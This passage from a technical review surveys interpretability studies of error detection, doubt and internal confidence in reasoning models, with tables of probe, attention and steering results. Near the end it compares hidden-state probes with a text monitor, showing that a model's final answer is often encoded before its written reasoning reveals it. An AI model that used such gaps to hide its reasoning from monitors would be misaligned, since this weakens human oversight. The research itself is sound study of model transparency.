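If timing is the problem, supplying the sum earlier should help. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B at the first digit of the result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Because the model always predicts the next token, its state at the "1" in "5 + 8 = 1" should contain the prediction of a 3 by the higher layers. The intervention adds this prediction at the next position, where the text has a 6, before the consistency heads run.

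Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 per cent. This must mean percentage points, because the paper describes the gap as effectively closed, and a relative increase of 81 per cent would raise accuracy only from 12.4 to about 22 per cent. Accuracy on solutions with only the result wrong did not fall much, so the added state did not simply overwrite the information already there.

The mathematics model and Phi-3-Mini also improved greatly. Llama-3.2-3B improved less, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the method. Another possible reason is that Llama reads a number like "16" as a single token instead of splitting it into digits. It then has no second digit left to predict, so its hidden state at that token may hold less of the correct sum.

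This result is the paper's best evidence for the timing explanation, because the added state came from the model's own computation. It shows that the model can use the sum to judge the solution if the sum is available early enough. It doesn't show that timing is the only obstacle, because the method adds the whole hidden state from layer 22, which contains much more than the sum.

### When the model can write out the sum

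Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only additions of two single-digit numbers, in small models that had to give a verdict immediately. A model with a chain of thought can redo the addition before it judges. Once it writes "5 + 8 = 13", every later token can attend to the 13 from the first layer. Writing the sum down therefore has much the same effect as moving the hidden state from layer 22 to layer 1. It also turns a consistent error into an inconsistent one, because the text now contains both 13 and 16.

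This helps only if the model actually redoes the sum. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it did not. A 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 was given a solution containing 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. The model went back over the calculation, wrote 30 again and approved it, although the sum is 29. A larger model with room to reason can make the same kind of mistake, perhaps because the wrong number is already in the text and easy to copy.

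To see how common such failures are, Phan and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the chains of thought of three distilled R1 models (8 to 32 billion parameters) and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K problems, the R1 models corrected the error within the chain of thought in fewer than 6 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected it in 42.7 per cent of cases, and in 81.9 per cent on the harder MATH500 problems. The R1 models still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 per cent of the GSM8K cases after ending the chain of thought with a wrong one.

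Phan and colleagues interpret these silent recoveries as a hidden ability to detect errors, but the model may just redo the sum when it writes its reply. They tried to rule this out by hiding the question and by making the reply begin with a phrase that tied it to the preceding reasoning, and the recoveries continued. Neither test fully rules it out, because the model needs only the two numbers to redo 3 + 4, and the chain of thought may still contain them.

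The models recovered from their own errors much less often than from errors the researchers inserted. Going by the outcomes reported for the four models, when a chain of thought on a GSM8K problem ended in a wrong answer, the reply was right in only about 5 to 11 per cent of cases. This fits Tsui's finding that models corrected few of their own errors even when a user presented them. Results for planted errors, including those in *The Validation Gap*, may therefore be a poor guide to how models handle their own.

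### Error detection in larger models

Phan and colleagues also found a direction in the hidden states that affects error detection. They computed it by averaging the states over the tokens of the final answer, then subtracting the average for normal runs from the average for runs that had recovered from an inserted error. Adding this direction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77 to nearly 90 per cent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50. On a set of solutions to olympiad problems, adding it improved the detection of wrong steps by about 5 per cent in all four models. In some cases it also made Qwen3-4B reject more correct solutions, so part of the effect may be a greater tendency to judge any solution wrong. The experiments do not identify the attention heads that produce the direction.

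Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, came closer to locating a check in a larger model. They asked Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, trivia questions, then showed the model its answers and asked whether they were correct. It labelled 98 per cent of the right answers and 68 per cent of the wrong ones as correct. A consistency head would not help here, because the prompt contains no second copy of the answer to compare.

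The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09). They then restored the original hidden states at one position and one layer at a time.

| Position restored | Layer | Recovery of d′ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | about 100 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | about 74 |
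| Last token of the prompt | 35 | about 107 |

The information seems to start at the answer and reach the end of the prompt in later layers. Probes could also predict the verdict from other positions after the answer, but restoring those positions had no effect. Disabling the line break alone changed nothing, but disabling it together with the last token of the answer did more damage in the middle layers than disabling that token alone, so the two positions appear to carry some of the same information. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

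Both of these studies trace error detection to directions or positions, so they don't show whether larger models have consistency heads. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) examines individual reasoning steps in more detail and finds that wrong steps leave recognisable patterns in the model's internal computation. These patterns differ between kinds of task, and changing a single feature corrected some faulty steps. But an outside classifier detects the errors, and the study leaves out reasoning models because their backtracking makes individual steps hard to isolate.

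The LessWrong forum post *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1* describes a direction in R1 that acts mostly through later components rather than by changing the next word directly. The affected outputs tended to begin with "Wait", so its author could not rule out that the direction belongs to a narrow mechanism for producing that word.

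## Where does attention go when a model doubts its answer?

DeepSeek-R1 can count the r's in "strawberry", get three, and still recheck the count several times. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li et al., 2025) argues that the model guesses two as soon as it reads the question, and that the conflict between the guess and the count keeps it checking. The paper also finds that, in a smaller related model, attention turns back to the question when the model writes "Wait". The experiments support some parts of this explanation much better than others.

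### Measuring a first guess

The model's guess usually doesn't appear in the text, so Dang and colleagues had to elicit it. They began the chain of thought with a sentence saying the model would answer without thinking more, ended the chain there, and had the model answer immediately. They collected 64 of these direct answers for every question, using several wordings, because a guess can be spread over more than one answer.

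They then compared the direct answers with the answer the model reached by reasoning normally. For questions with a numerical answer, the deviation is

D = (1/64) Σ |direct answer − reasoned answer|

If 40 of the 64 direct answers are 2, the other 24 are 3, and the reasoned answer is 3, then D is 40/64, or 0.625. For multiple-choice questions, D is the share of direct answers that differ from the reasoned one.

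Dang and colleagues studied three open-weight reasoning models, R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1. The tasks included AIME problems, counting letters in words (asked in Chinese or English), and KnowLogic, a set of four-option logic questions that can have several right answers. For each task, they split the questions into low-deviation and high-deviation halves and compared the length of the reasoning.

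| Task | Model | Direct answers right (%) | Reasoned answers right (%) | Tokens, low deviation | Tokens, high deviation | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting (Chinese) | R1 | 55.8 | 99.2 | 557 | 736 | 32.1 |
| | QwQ-32B | 36.8 | 92.6 | 716 | 866 | 21.0 |
| | R1 distilled, 14B | 17.3 | 73.3 | 944 | 1,229 | 30.1 |
| KnowLogic | R1 | 29.4 | 54.0 | 2,966 | 4,214 | 42.1 |
| | QwQ-32B | 29.7 | 51.6 | 5,695 | 7,167 | 25.9 |
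| | R1 distilled, 14B | 24.9 | 27.2 | 5,714 | 6,928 | 21.2 |
| AIME 2024 | R1 | 3.3 | 76.7 | 7,935 | 9,764 | 23.6 |
| | QwQ-32B | 0.0 | 73.3 | 10,240 | 13,522 | 32.1 |
| | R1 distilled, 14B | 0.0 | 63.3 | 8,882 | 12,710 | 43.1 |

The reasoning is longer in the high-deviation half in all nine rows. The AIME rows are weak evidence on their own because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, far fewer than the letter-counting set, and each model reasoned through each problem once. Based on the standard deviations Dang and colleagues report, the AIME differences are only 0.8 to 1.6 times their standard errors, so chance could produce any one of them.

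Harder questions might produce both worse guesses and longer reasoning. To check this, Dang and colleagues counted the tokens each model wrote before it first stated an answer. Within a task, this number was mostly similar at all levels of deviation, so the extra length came after the first answer. But on KnowLogic, R1 reached its first answer sooner on the questions with the lowest deviation, which may have been because those questions were easier.

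The multiple-choice measure also barely separates a model that consistently makes the same wrong guess from one that has no particular guess. A KnowLogic question has 15 possible combinations of options. If all 64 direct answers give the same wrong combination, the deviation is 100 per cent. If they are spread evenly over all 15, it is still 93 per cent, although there is no particular guess to cause a conflict. The longer reasoning on questions with high deviation could therefore come from general uncertainty.

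Some reasoning traces never finish because the model gets stuck repeating the same text. When the distilled R1 counted letters, this happened in 6.6 per cent of cases where the last number in the output was far from the direct answers, and in 2.8 per cent of cases where it was close. Dang and colleagues suggest that early reflections make further reflections more likely until the model falls into a loop. The figures fit that explanation but are only correlational, and the last number in a looping trace may be one that the model would never have given as its answer.

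### Removing the question and changing the guess

Two experiments on the distilled R1 go beyond correlation. In one, the software deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had stated an answer, and the model continued with only its own reasoning to go on. Dang and colleagues measured the reduction as

r = (original length − length after removal) / (original length − position of first answer)

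so r is the share of the later reasoning that disappears. For AIME 2024 it is (10,796 − 7,706) / (10,796 − 5,023), or 53.5 per cent.

| Task | Position of first answer | Tokens, original | Tokens, question removed | r (%) | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, question removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting (English) | 259 | 541 | 453 | 31.1 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Letter counting (Chinese) | 245 | 1,082 | 783 | 35.8 | 73.4 | 72.9 |
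| KnowLogic | 4,922 | 6,321 | 5,858 | 33.1 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 5,023 | 10,796 | 7,706 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 4,323 | 13,429 | 10,303 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 46.7 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the letter-counting tasks and rose on the others. The gain was one problem on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025. Dang and colleagues attribute the improvements on the harder tasks largely to traces that had been stuck in a loop.

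The experiment shows that the presence of the question prolongs the reasoning, but not that the first guess is responsible, because a model without the question also can't reread it to make sensible checks, such as whether it counted the right letter. The gap between the two halves gives some evidence that the guess is responsible. On the Chinese letter-counting questions, reasoning in the high-deviation half was 31.5 per cent longer than in the low-deviation half before the question was removed, and 15.2 per cent longer afterwards. Shortening the reasoning does not always narrow the gap so much. When Dang and colleagues trained the model on traces cut soon after the first right answer, its reasoning became less than half as long, but the gap was still 26.7 per cent.

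The other experiment changed the model's guess without changing the question. Dang and colleagues took the 500 letter-counting questions with the lowest deviation and the 500 with the highest. They wrote 50 versions of a plain statement for each question, such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'", and trained the model on them. The statements were false for the low-deviation questions, to create a conflict, and true for the high-deviation questions, to remove one. They trained control models on true or false statements about other words.

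| Questions | Statements in training | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low deviation | false, about other words | 356 | 89.5 |
| | false, about the same words | 455 | 83.4 |
| High deviation | true, about other words | 601 | 67.0 |
| | true, about the same words | 412 | 76.6 |

Training on false statements about the tested words lengthened the model's reasoning by 28 per cent, and training on true ones shortened it by 31 per cent. With 500 questions in each group, both differences are more than four times their standard errors. This is the best evidence that a conflicting belief makes the model reason for longer, because the question and the task stay the same. However, the training also changed how often the model was right, so it affected more than a silent first impression. The model may have written the false statement in its chain of thought and then rebutted it. The lengths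 also cover the whole response, so some of the change may come before the first answer.

### Attention when the model writes "Wait"

A guess made at the start can still matter after hundreds of tokens of careful counting. Dang and colleagues propose that this happens because the model attends to the question again when it either continues checking or stops, and that this brings the guess back. In the strawberry example, they compared attention when the model writes "three" as its result with attention when it then writes "Wait". At "Wait", the model attends more to the question, its own restatement of the question and its earlier hesitations, and less to the letter-by-letter count that produced the three.

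To test whether this holds more generally, they sorted the preceding tokens into the question, intermediate results (such as "3" or "three") and everything else. For a token at position p, the score for a category c is

s = (1/N) Σ aᵢ / (1/p)

where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i and the sum runs over the N earlier tokens in the category. Dividing by 1/p compares each weight with the weight the token would get if attention were spread evenly. At position 500, an even share is 0.002. If the question's tokens receive 0.0005 each on average, the score is 0.25, and if they receive 0.002 each, it is 1. Dang and colleagues left out the first three tokens of each text, because models often give these a lot of attention whatever they contain.

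In layers 21 to 30 of the distilled R1's 48 layers, attention to the question was low during most of the reasoning but rose to more than four times that level when the model reflected. Attention to intermediate results also rose, but by less. The effect depends on the layer. The paper's appendix on the other layers reports no marked rise in attention to the question, although a figure caption describes the same trend in those layers.

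Position could account for some of the rise. Dividing by 1/p multiplies the attention weight by p, so an unchanged weight of 0.002 gives a score of 0.4 at position 200 and 1.2 at position 600. If reflections tend to come later in a trace than other tokens, they will score higher even if the model's attention does not shift. A second analysis largely avoids this problem. Dang and colleagues compared the first five reflections in each trace with four random positions between each pair, and the question still received more attention at the reflections.

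The rise shrank with each reflection. Since the normalisation favours later positions, the actual weights must have fallen even faster. Dang and colleagues suspect that attention to the question becomes diluted as the text grows, so the model gradually relies more on its reasoning than on its guess.

They looked for this change in 100 letter-counting problems where the most common direct answer was 2 but the model correctly ended on 3. After each sentence of reasoning, they stopped the model and measured the probability it gave to 2 and to 3. On average, the guess of 2 had no visible influence once the model had spelled out the word, which took one step. The probability of 2 fell gradually only in a subset of problems with an especially strong bias. For a typical problem, the guess seems to stop influencing the model before most of the rechecking starts, unless its influence continues in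 a form that this test misses.

Information about the direct answer may well remain in the hidden states. A probe could predict the most common direct answer with over 72 per cent accuracy from the hidden state just before a reflection, compared with 85 per cent from the hidden states of the question. But the model may no longer use that information.

The interventions show that the question and the model's prior belief affect how long it reasons. None of them changes attention, so the claim that attention brings the guess back remains a hypothesis. We would expect attention to the question to increase either way, because a model that actually rechecks its answer also has to use the question, just as the heads in the CountDown model attend to the target. Blocking attention to the question only at reflections would test the link directly.

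Dang and colleagues used attention as a signal for stopping. When the model's attention to the question, measured at the end of a sentence, was above the 95th percentile, the software ended the reasoning and had the model answer. This cut the average length by more than half, while accuracy fell from 73.4 to 72.9 per cent. They did not compare this method with stopping equally early at arbitrary sentences, which might have worked as well on a task where the first answer is usually the final one.

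### Sentences that later reasoning returns to

Attention can also run in the other direction, from later reasoning back to an expression of doubt. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Anchors*, using the same distilled R1 with 14 billion parameters. They took one right and one wrong trace for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They used GPT-4o to label every sentence by function, such as planning, calculating, recalling a fact, expressing uncertainty or checking earlier work.

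For each attention head, they averaged the weights between tokens to get the attention of every sentence to every earlier one. They then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later sentences at least four sentences away. Some heads spread this attention fairly evenly, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. Kurtosis measures the difference:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / [average of (x − mean)²]²

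Suppose two heads each give ten sentences an average of 2 units of attention. One head gives five sentences 1 unit and five sentences 3 units. Every value is 1 away from the mean, so the kurtosis is 1. The other head gives nine sentences 1 unit and the tenth 11 units. The average squared distance from the mean is (9 × 1 + 81)/10 = 9, the average fourth power of the distance is (9 × 1 + 6,561)/10 = 657, and the kurtosis is 657/9² = 8.1. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with high kurtosis receiver heads.

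These heads are fairly consistent. When Bogdan and colleagues divided the problems into two sets, a head's kurtosis in one set correlated with its kurtosis in the other at 0.67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences (an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads).

The receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and little to calculations. The same three kinds of sentence received the most attention in a distilled R1 with 8 billion parameters, based on Llama, although the differences were smaller. So when a model writes that it may have made a mistake, these heads attend more to that remark during later reasoning than to the arithmetic around it.

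A sentence can attract attention without having much effect on the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues measured this effect by having the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning, then compared the final answers with those from the second set. Plans and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, changed the answers most. Sentences that checked earlier work changed them less, which fits the finding that most rechecks confirm what the model already had. Across all sentences, the attention a sentence got from receiver heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences.

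A sentence's position also affects how much attention it can receive. The attention weights from one token sum to 1, so tokens soon after an early sentence divide their attention among few sentences, while tokens after a late sentence always divide it among many. But a late sentence is closer to all the sentences that follow it, and nearby text tends to get more attention. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects explain their results, but they corrected for them only by ignoring close neighbours.

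One experiment tested whether the model needs its receiver heads by switching off the heads with the highest kurtosis and measuring accuracy on 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The control was to switch off the same number of other heads in the same layers.

| Heads switched off (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads (%) | Accuracy without other heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.1 | 64.1 |
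| 256 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| 512 | 27.7 | 37.3 |

With 128 heads turned off, accuracy did not differ significantly from normal in either condition. The gap between the two kinds of head became significant only at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads, when turning off either kind seriously reduced accuracy. At that number, more than half of the heads in some late layers counted as receivers, so the two sets overlapped slightly. The result suggests that receiver heads play a modest special role in solving problems. But the experiment measured only accuracy, not whether the model still expressed doubt, so it provides no evidence about checking in particular.

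Reasoning training may strengthen this focus. Bogdan and colleagues ran the traces through the ordinary Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The top heads of the distilled R1 gave the most attended sentences up to 1.8 times as much attention as the ordinary model's did. The Llama-based model showed no such difference from its base model, so the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

### Following one doubt through a trace

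Bogdan and colleagues also intervened on attention itself. They blocked all later attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each sentence after it. Their main example is a question about how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. (Hexadecimal numbers use base 16.)

The distilled R1 first calculates 20 bits, four for each of the five digits. It then writes that it should make sure, and converts the number to decimal. The result, 419,430, lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the number has 19 bits. After finding this discrepancy, the model rechecks the conversion, gets the same result, and finally works out that leading zeros don't count. The first 6 is 0110, so it adds only three bits.

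The model wrote that it should make sure of its answer of 20. Blocking attention to that sentence strongly affected two distant sentences, one stating the conflicting answer of 19 and the other explaining the leading zeros. Blocking attention to the sentence stating 19 affected the one where the model asks why the two answers differ. When the model rechecked the decimal conversion, it depended on the sentence where it had first stated 419,430. In this trace, the doubt led the model to a second method, kept both results under consideration and helped it explain the difference.

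This result comes from one trace, and completely blocking attention to a sentence puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Over all 20 traces, the effects of blocking attention correlated only weakly with the effects of replacing sentences (0.20 overall, 0.34 for sentences less than five apart).

In another trace, the model doubted its answer but still ended with a wrong one. The problem was to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The model calculated 187 − 98 = 89 and wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue with and without that sentence, and found that it made each of five later checking sentences 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. This matches the suggestion by Dang and colleagues that one reflection makes others more likely. The mistake was in the units place, where the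 model had counted 48 fours instead of 49, but one of the checks prompted by the doubt went back over the hundreds place.

### How the final answer reads the reasoning

After the chain of thought ends, the model must write an answer from it, and a chain with many reversals may contain several candidate answers. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined attention at this stage in three distilled R1 models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Heads were ranked by how much attention the answer's tokens gave to the reasoning. Most of the top ten in each model were in the middle layers, and the paper calls these "reasoning-focus heads". Some heads in early layers also scored highly, but only because they attended almost evenly to earlier tokens, so the long reasoning received a large share of their attention.

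Zhang and colleagues plotted one such head for each model on three mathematics problems. In most of the nine plots, attention starts at the beginning of the reasoning and moves forward through it as the model writes the answer. It often stops near a "wait" or "alternatively". They explain that these words tend to follow a completed solution, so by then the model has used what it needs for the answer. In some plots, a second line of attention runs in parallel, from one reflection to another. This line probably follows an alternative solution or a check, which the model reads together with the first solution while writing a single answer.

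One of these heads may help explain an error. The 1.5-billion-parameter model should have simplified an expression to 6r² − 4r − 24, but wrote 6r² − 4r. Midway through a check, it had written that the constant term, C, was 0. At that point the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored, so the model may have confused the cubic term with the constant. This head is more informative than the average over all heads, which mostly showed attention to nearby words, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the explanation by changing the head's output.

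The study used activation patching to test whether the reasoning affects the answer at all. In one pair of prompts, the model had to choose 5 or 6 as the number of sides of a pentagon or a hexagon. Copying the hidden state of the decisive number in the reasoning from one run into the other moved the prediction by up to about half the distance between the two runs. This shows the answer depends on the reasoning tokens. But the patch replaced whole hidden states, and the study doesn't report switching off the reasoning-focus heads, so these heads' role is unproven.

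Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, found the same forward movement in two of the same models (7 and 8 billion parameters) and in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, using GSM8K problems. They tracked it with the centroid, the average position in the reasoning that an answer token attends to:

centroid = Σ (position × attention weight)

Positions run from 0 to 1, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If a token gives weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 to positions 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its centroid is 0.825. The centroid can mislead when a token attends to two places at once. A token that splits its attention equally between positions 0.25 and 1 has a centroid of 0.625, a position it does not attend to.

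In correct answers, the centroid usually moved steadily forward, and attention kept returning to a few important steps, such as the problem's conditions, the plan, reflections and the conclusion. In incorrect answers, attention was often scattered. Three people judged the attention patterns of 200 solutions by the 8-billion-parameter model and agreed on 197.

| | Focused reading | Scattered reading |
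|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 159 | 12 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 23 |

When the model's reading of its reasoning was focused, 98 per cent of its answers were right, compared with 34 per cent when its reading was scattered. A further sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions showed a similar difference. However, a confused chain of thought could cause both the scattered reading and the wrong answer. Separating the effect of reading from that of trace quality would require traces of equal quality that the model reads in different ways.

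In one case, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the right result in a long trace that kept repeating "wait", then gave a wrong answer. Its attention was spread thinly over the whole trace, and the centroid of that attention moved back and forth within the same region instead of advancing. Since the trace contained the right result, the failure arose while the model was writing the answer. Repeated doubt could therefore make a result harder to pick out even when it doesn't change the result. A single example can't show how often this happens.

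Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the reading by steering the model. They took the difference between hidden states from right answers with focused reading and those from wrong answers with scattered reading, and added it to the model's hidden states as it wrote. On GSM8K, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.8 to 88.1 per cent. A standard direction, based only on whether answers were right or wrong, raised it to 86.7. The extra gain may come partly from selecting examples from a larger pool. When they selected from the standard pool instead, the results were about as good as the standard method's or slightly better, with fewer examples. The method also does not act on attention directly. The two groups of examples still differ in correctness, so the direction may capture much besides a way of reading.

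### When a marker fails to end the reasoning

Reasoning models write a special marker between the chain of thought and the answer. Some methods save computing time by inserting this marker early, once the model seems confident of its answer. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the model sometimes goes on reasoning where the answer should be, and later writes the marker again. The paper tested two of these methods on mathematics and science questions. The table gives the average share of responses with a second marker.

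| Model | Stops when confident (%) | Stops when answers agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| R1 distilled, 14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

The two models with 14 billion parameters differ greatly, so size alone does not explain the problem. When the distilled one worked on MATH problems, a second marker never appeared after one that the model had written itself, but one appeared in about 40 per cent of cases where the software had cut off more than 90 per cent of the reasoning. The text before the second marker typically contained one or three uses of "Wait", depending on the stopping method, and the text after it typically contained none. The text before the second marker also tended to be longer when the software had cut off more reasoning, as if the model were resuming the missing part.

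Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens pay the inserted marker too little attention. To test this, they added a constant α to the marker's attention score before softmax, in every head and layer, for all tokens written afterwards. This turns a weight w into

w × e^α / (1 − w + w × e^α)

With α = 2, a weight of 0.01 becomes about 0.07. Raising attention to the marker this way reduced the continued reasoning, and lowering attention to it often led to more. On the distilled R1, raising attention to other tokens, including the one just before the marker, did not have the same effect. The researchers changed only attention, so the effect is causal.

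Weak attention was not necessarily the original cause. Strengthening attention to the stop marker may end the reasoning even if the original attention was adequate. Zhang and colleagues found that answer tokens give very little attention to this marker even in ordinary responses, where the reasoning ends as it should, so a low weight alone cannot show whether the marker is working. Their figure is an average over all heads, and a few heads might still respond to the marker strongly.

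The continued reasoning was often useful, too. For the distilled R1 with 14 billion parameters, 99 MATH responses had a second marker, and 91.9 per cent of them were right. Increasing attention to the first marker lowered this to 79.8 per cent, and lowered accuracy on the corresponding 44 GSM8K responses from 84.1 to 68.2 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly on the responses that had ended properly, so the overall MATH score hardly changed (from 437 to 438 right answers out of 500). The software seems to have cut the model off too early in a number of cases, and the continued reasoning partly made up for this.

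### How widely these patterns hold

The forward movement of attention through the reasoning has the broadest support, because two research groups found it independently in four models. However, three of those models are distilled versions of R1, trained on reasoning traces from the same company, so they might share a way of writing answers that other reasoning models lack. Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the only model outside that family in either study.

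A single study found that receiver heads attend to plans, doubts and checks in two distilled R1 models, and it switched the heads off in only one of them. The greater attention to the question at reflections was observed in one model. The link between a conflicting first guess and longer reasoning also appears in two others, including the full R1, but Dang and colleagues changed the guess only in the distilled one. Koh and colleagues found that extra attention to the end marker had its effect in all four models they tested, but this result also comes from a single study.

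All this evidence concerns doubts that arise in a model's own reasoning or that continue after that reasoning has been cut short. A user who asks "Are you sure?" adds text that the model can attend to, and that text expresses the user's opinion as well as a request for a check. The model may then attend more to the challenge than to the original question, so we can't assume the same patterns hold when a user prompts the check.

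## Does written doubt match what the model represents internally?

A model that writes "Wait" after giving an answer may have low confidence in that answer, or it may only be following a habit from training. Because the text can be the same in both cases, researchers train probes to estimate confidence from the model's hidden states and compare the estimates with the text. So far they have found that written doubt is more common in traces where internal confidence is low, but does not reliably appear when confidence changes.

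### Reading correctness from hidden states

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer is right. They used QwQ-32B and five distilled versions of R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all of them open-weight reasoning models. They split each trace into chunks at words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check", and merged chunks without an answer into the closest chunk that had one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed Google model, extracted the answers and compared them with the known solution.

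The probe takes the last layer's hidden state e at the last token of a chunk. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w·e + b)

As before, w·e is a sum of products, and σ is the same function as in P(True). Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. With made-up values of e = (2, −1), w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, w·e + b is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and p is 0.73. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model on each of four sets of questions. Fifteen of the 24 probes had this simple form, and the others had one small extra layer.

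The table shows how well three of the probes worked on other sets of questions, for the distilled R1 with 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the calibration error (the average gap between the scores and the actual share of correct answers) in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
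| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME they still rank answers fairly well, but their scores no longer match the share of right answers. The probes trained on mathematics do little better than chance on the logic questions. (The results for the other five models are harder to compare, because the paper's transfer tables repeat this model's within-set figures for each of them.)

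Zhang and colleagues report a calibration error below 0.1 for probes tested on the kind of questions they were trained on, but three of their 24 figures are higher, up to 0.14. Accuracy alone can also mislead. QwQ-32B's probe correctly judged about 83 per cent of the answers on GSM8K, but it labelled almost every answer as right. The 8-billion-parameter model's probe reached 85 per cent accuracy on AIME, but its other scores suggest that only about 12 per cent of those answers were right, so labelling every answer "wrong" would have reached about 88 per cent.

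The probe may also be detecting how easy a problem is for the model rather than whether an answer is correct. Each MATH test problem supplies about seven intermediate answers, and many of them are probably the same, so recognising easy problems could be enough for a probe to do well. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would rule this out.

The same concern applies to the finding that a probe can predict correctness before the answer appears. A tenth of the way through a chunk, the probe's accuracy was about 65 per cent, compared with a peak of 79 per cent. About 70 per cent of the test answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been more accurate at that point. Both accuracy and AUROC rose as the answer approached, so the hidden state does seem to gain information.

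A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, which has no training in long reasoning, did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training strengthens self-verification. However, Llama-3.1-8B gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had far fewer training examples.

They also used a probe to stop the 8-billion-parameter model early on MATH problems, accepting the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent. At 0.9, it wrote 19 per cent fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. At 0.8, its accuracy was 87.4 per cent. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers used a similar number of tokens but gave an accuracy of about 82.5 per cent.

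Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to use it. The saving supports a weaker claim, that software can use the information once someone has trained a probe on known answers. It doesn't show whether the model itself has access to the probe's score when it decides to continue reasoning.

### Predicting the final answer in three ways

A probe for correctness cannot show which answer the model will give. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models, the full DeepSeek-R1 (R1-0528) and gpt-oss-120b, on four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. At many points in each trace, the researchers used three methods to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong.

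The attention probe reads the hidden states of all tokens so far. It learns how much weight to give each token when combining these states, then converts the result into a probability for each option. Forced answering ends the reasoning at that point and makes the model choose an option immediately. The text monitor is another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the reasoning so far and names the option the text favours, or replies "N/A" if there is none.

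Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU traces, the attention probe was right 88.0 per cent of the time. A linear probe on a single token was right 31.9 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues' linear probes worked because they read the state just after an answer, whereas most tokens in a trace seem to contain no usable record of the expected answer. An attention probe trained on random labels was right only 28.2 per cent of the time, so it had not learned to answer the questions by itself. Forced answers are better evidence than probe results that the model has a preference, because the model produces the answers itself.

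To compare the methods, Boppana and colleagues measured how quickly accuracy rises over a trace. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and the monitor's from 0.40 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.55, a difference of 0.40. A large difference means that the probe could already predict the answer before the text revealed it.

| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
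|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

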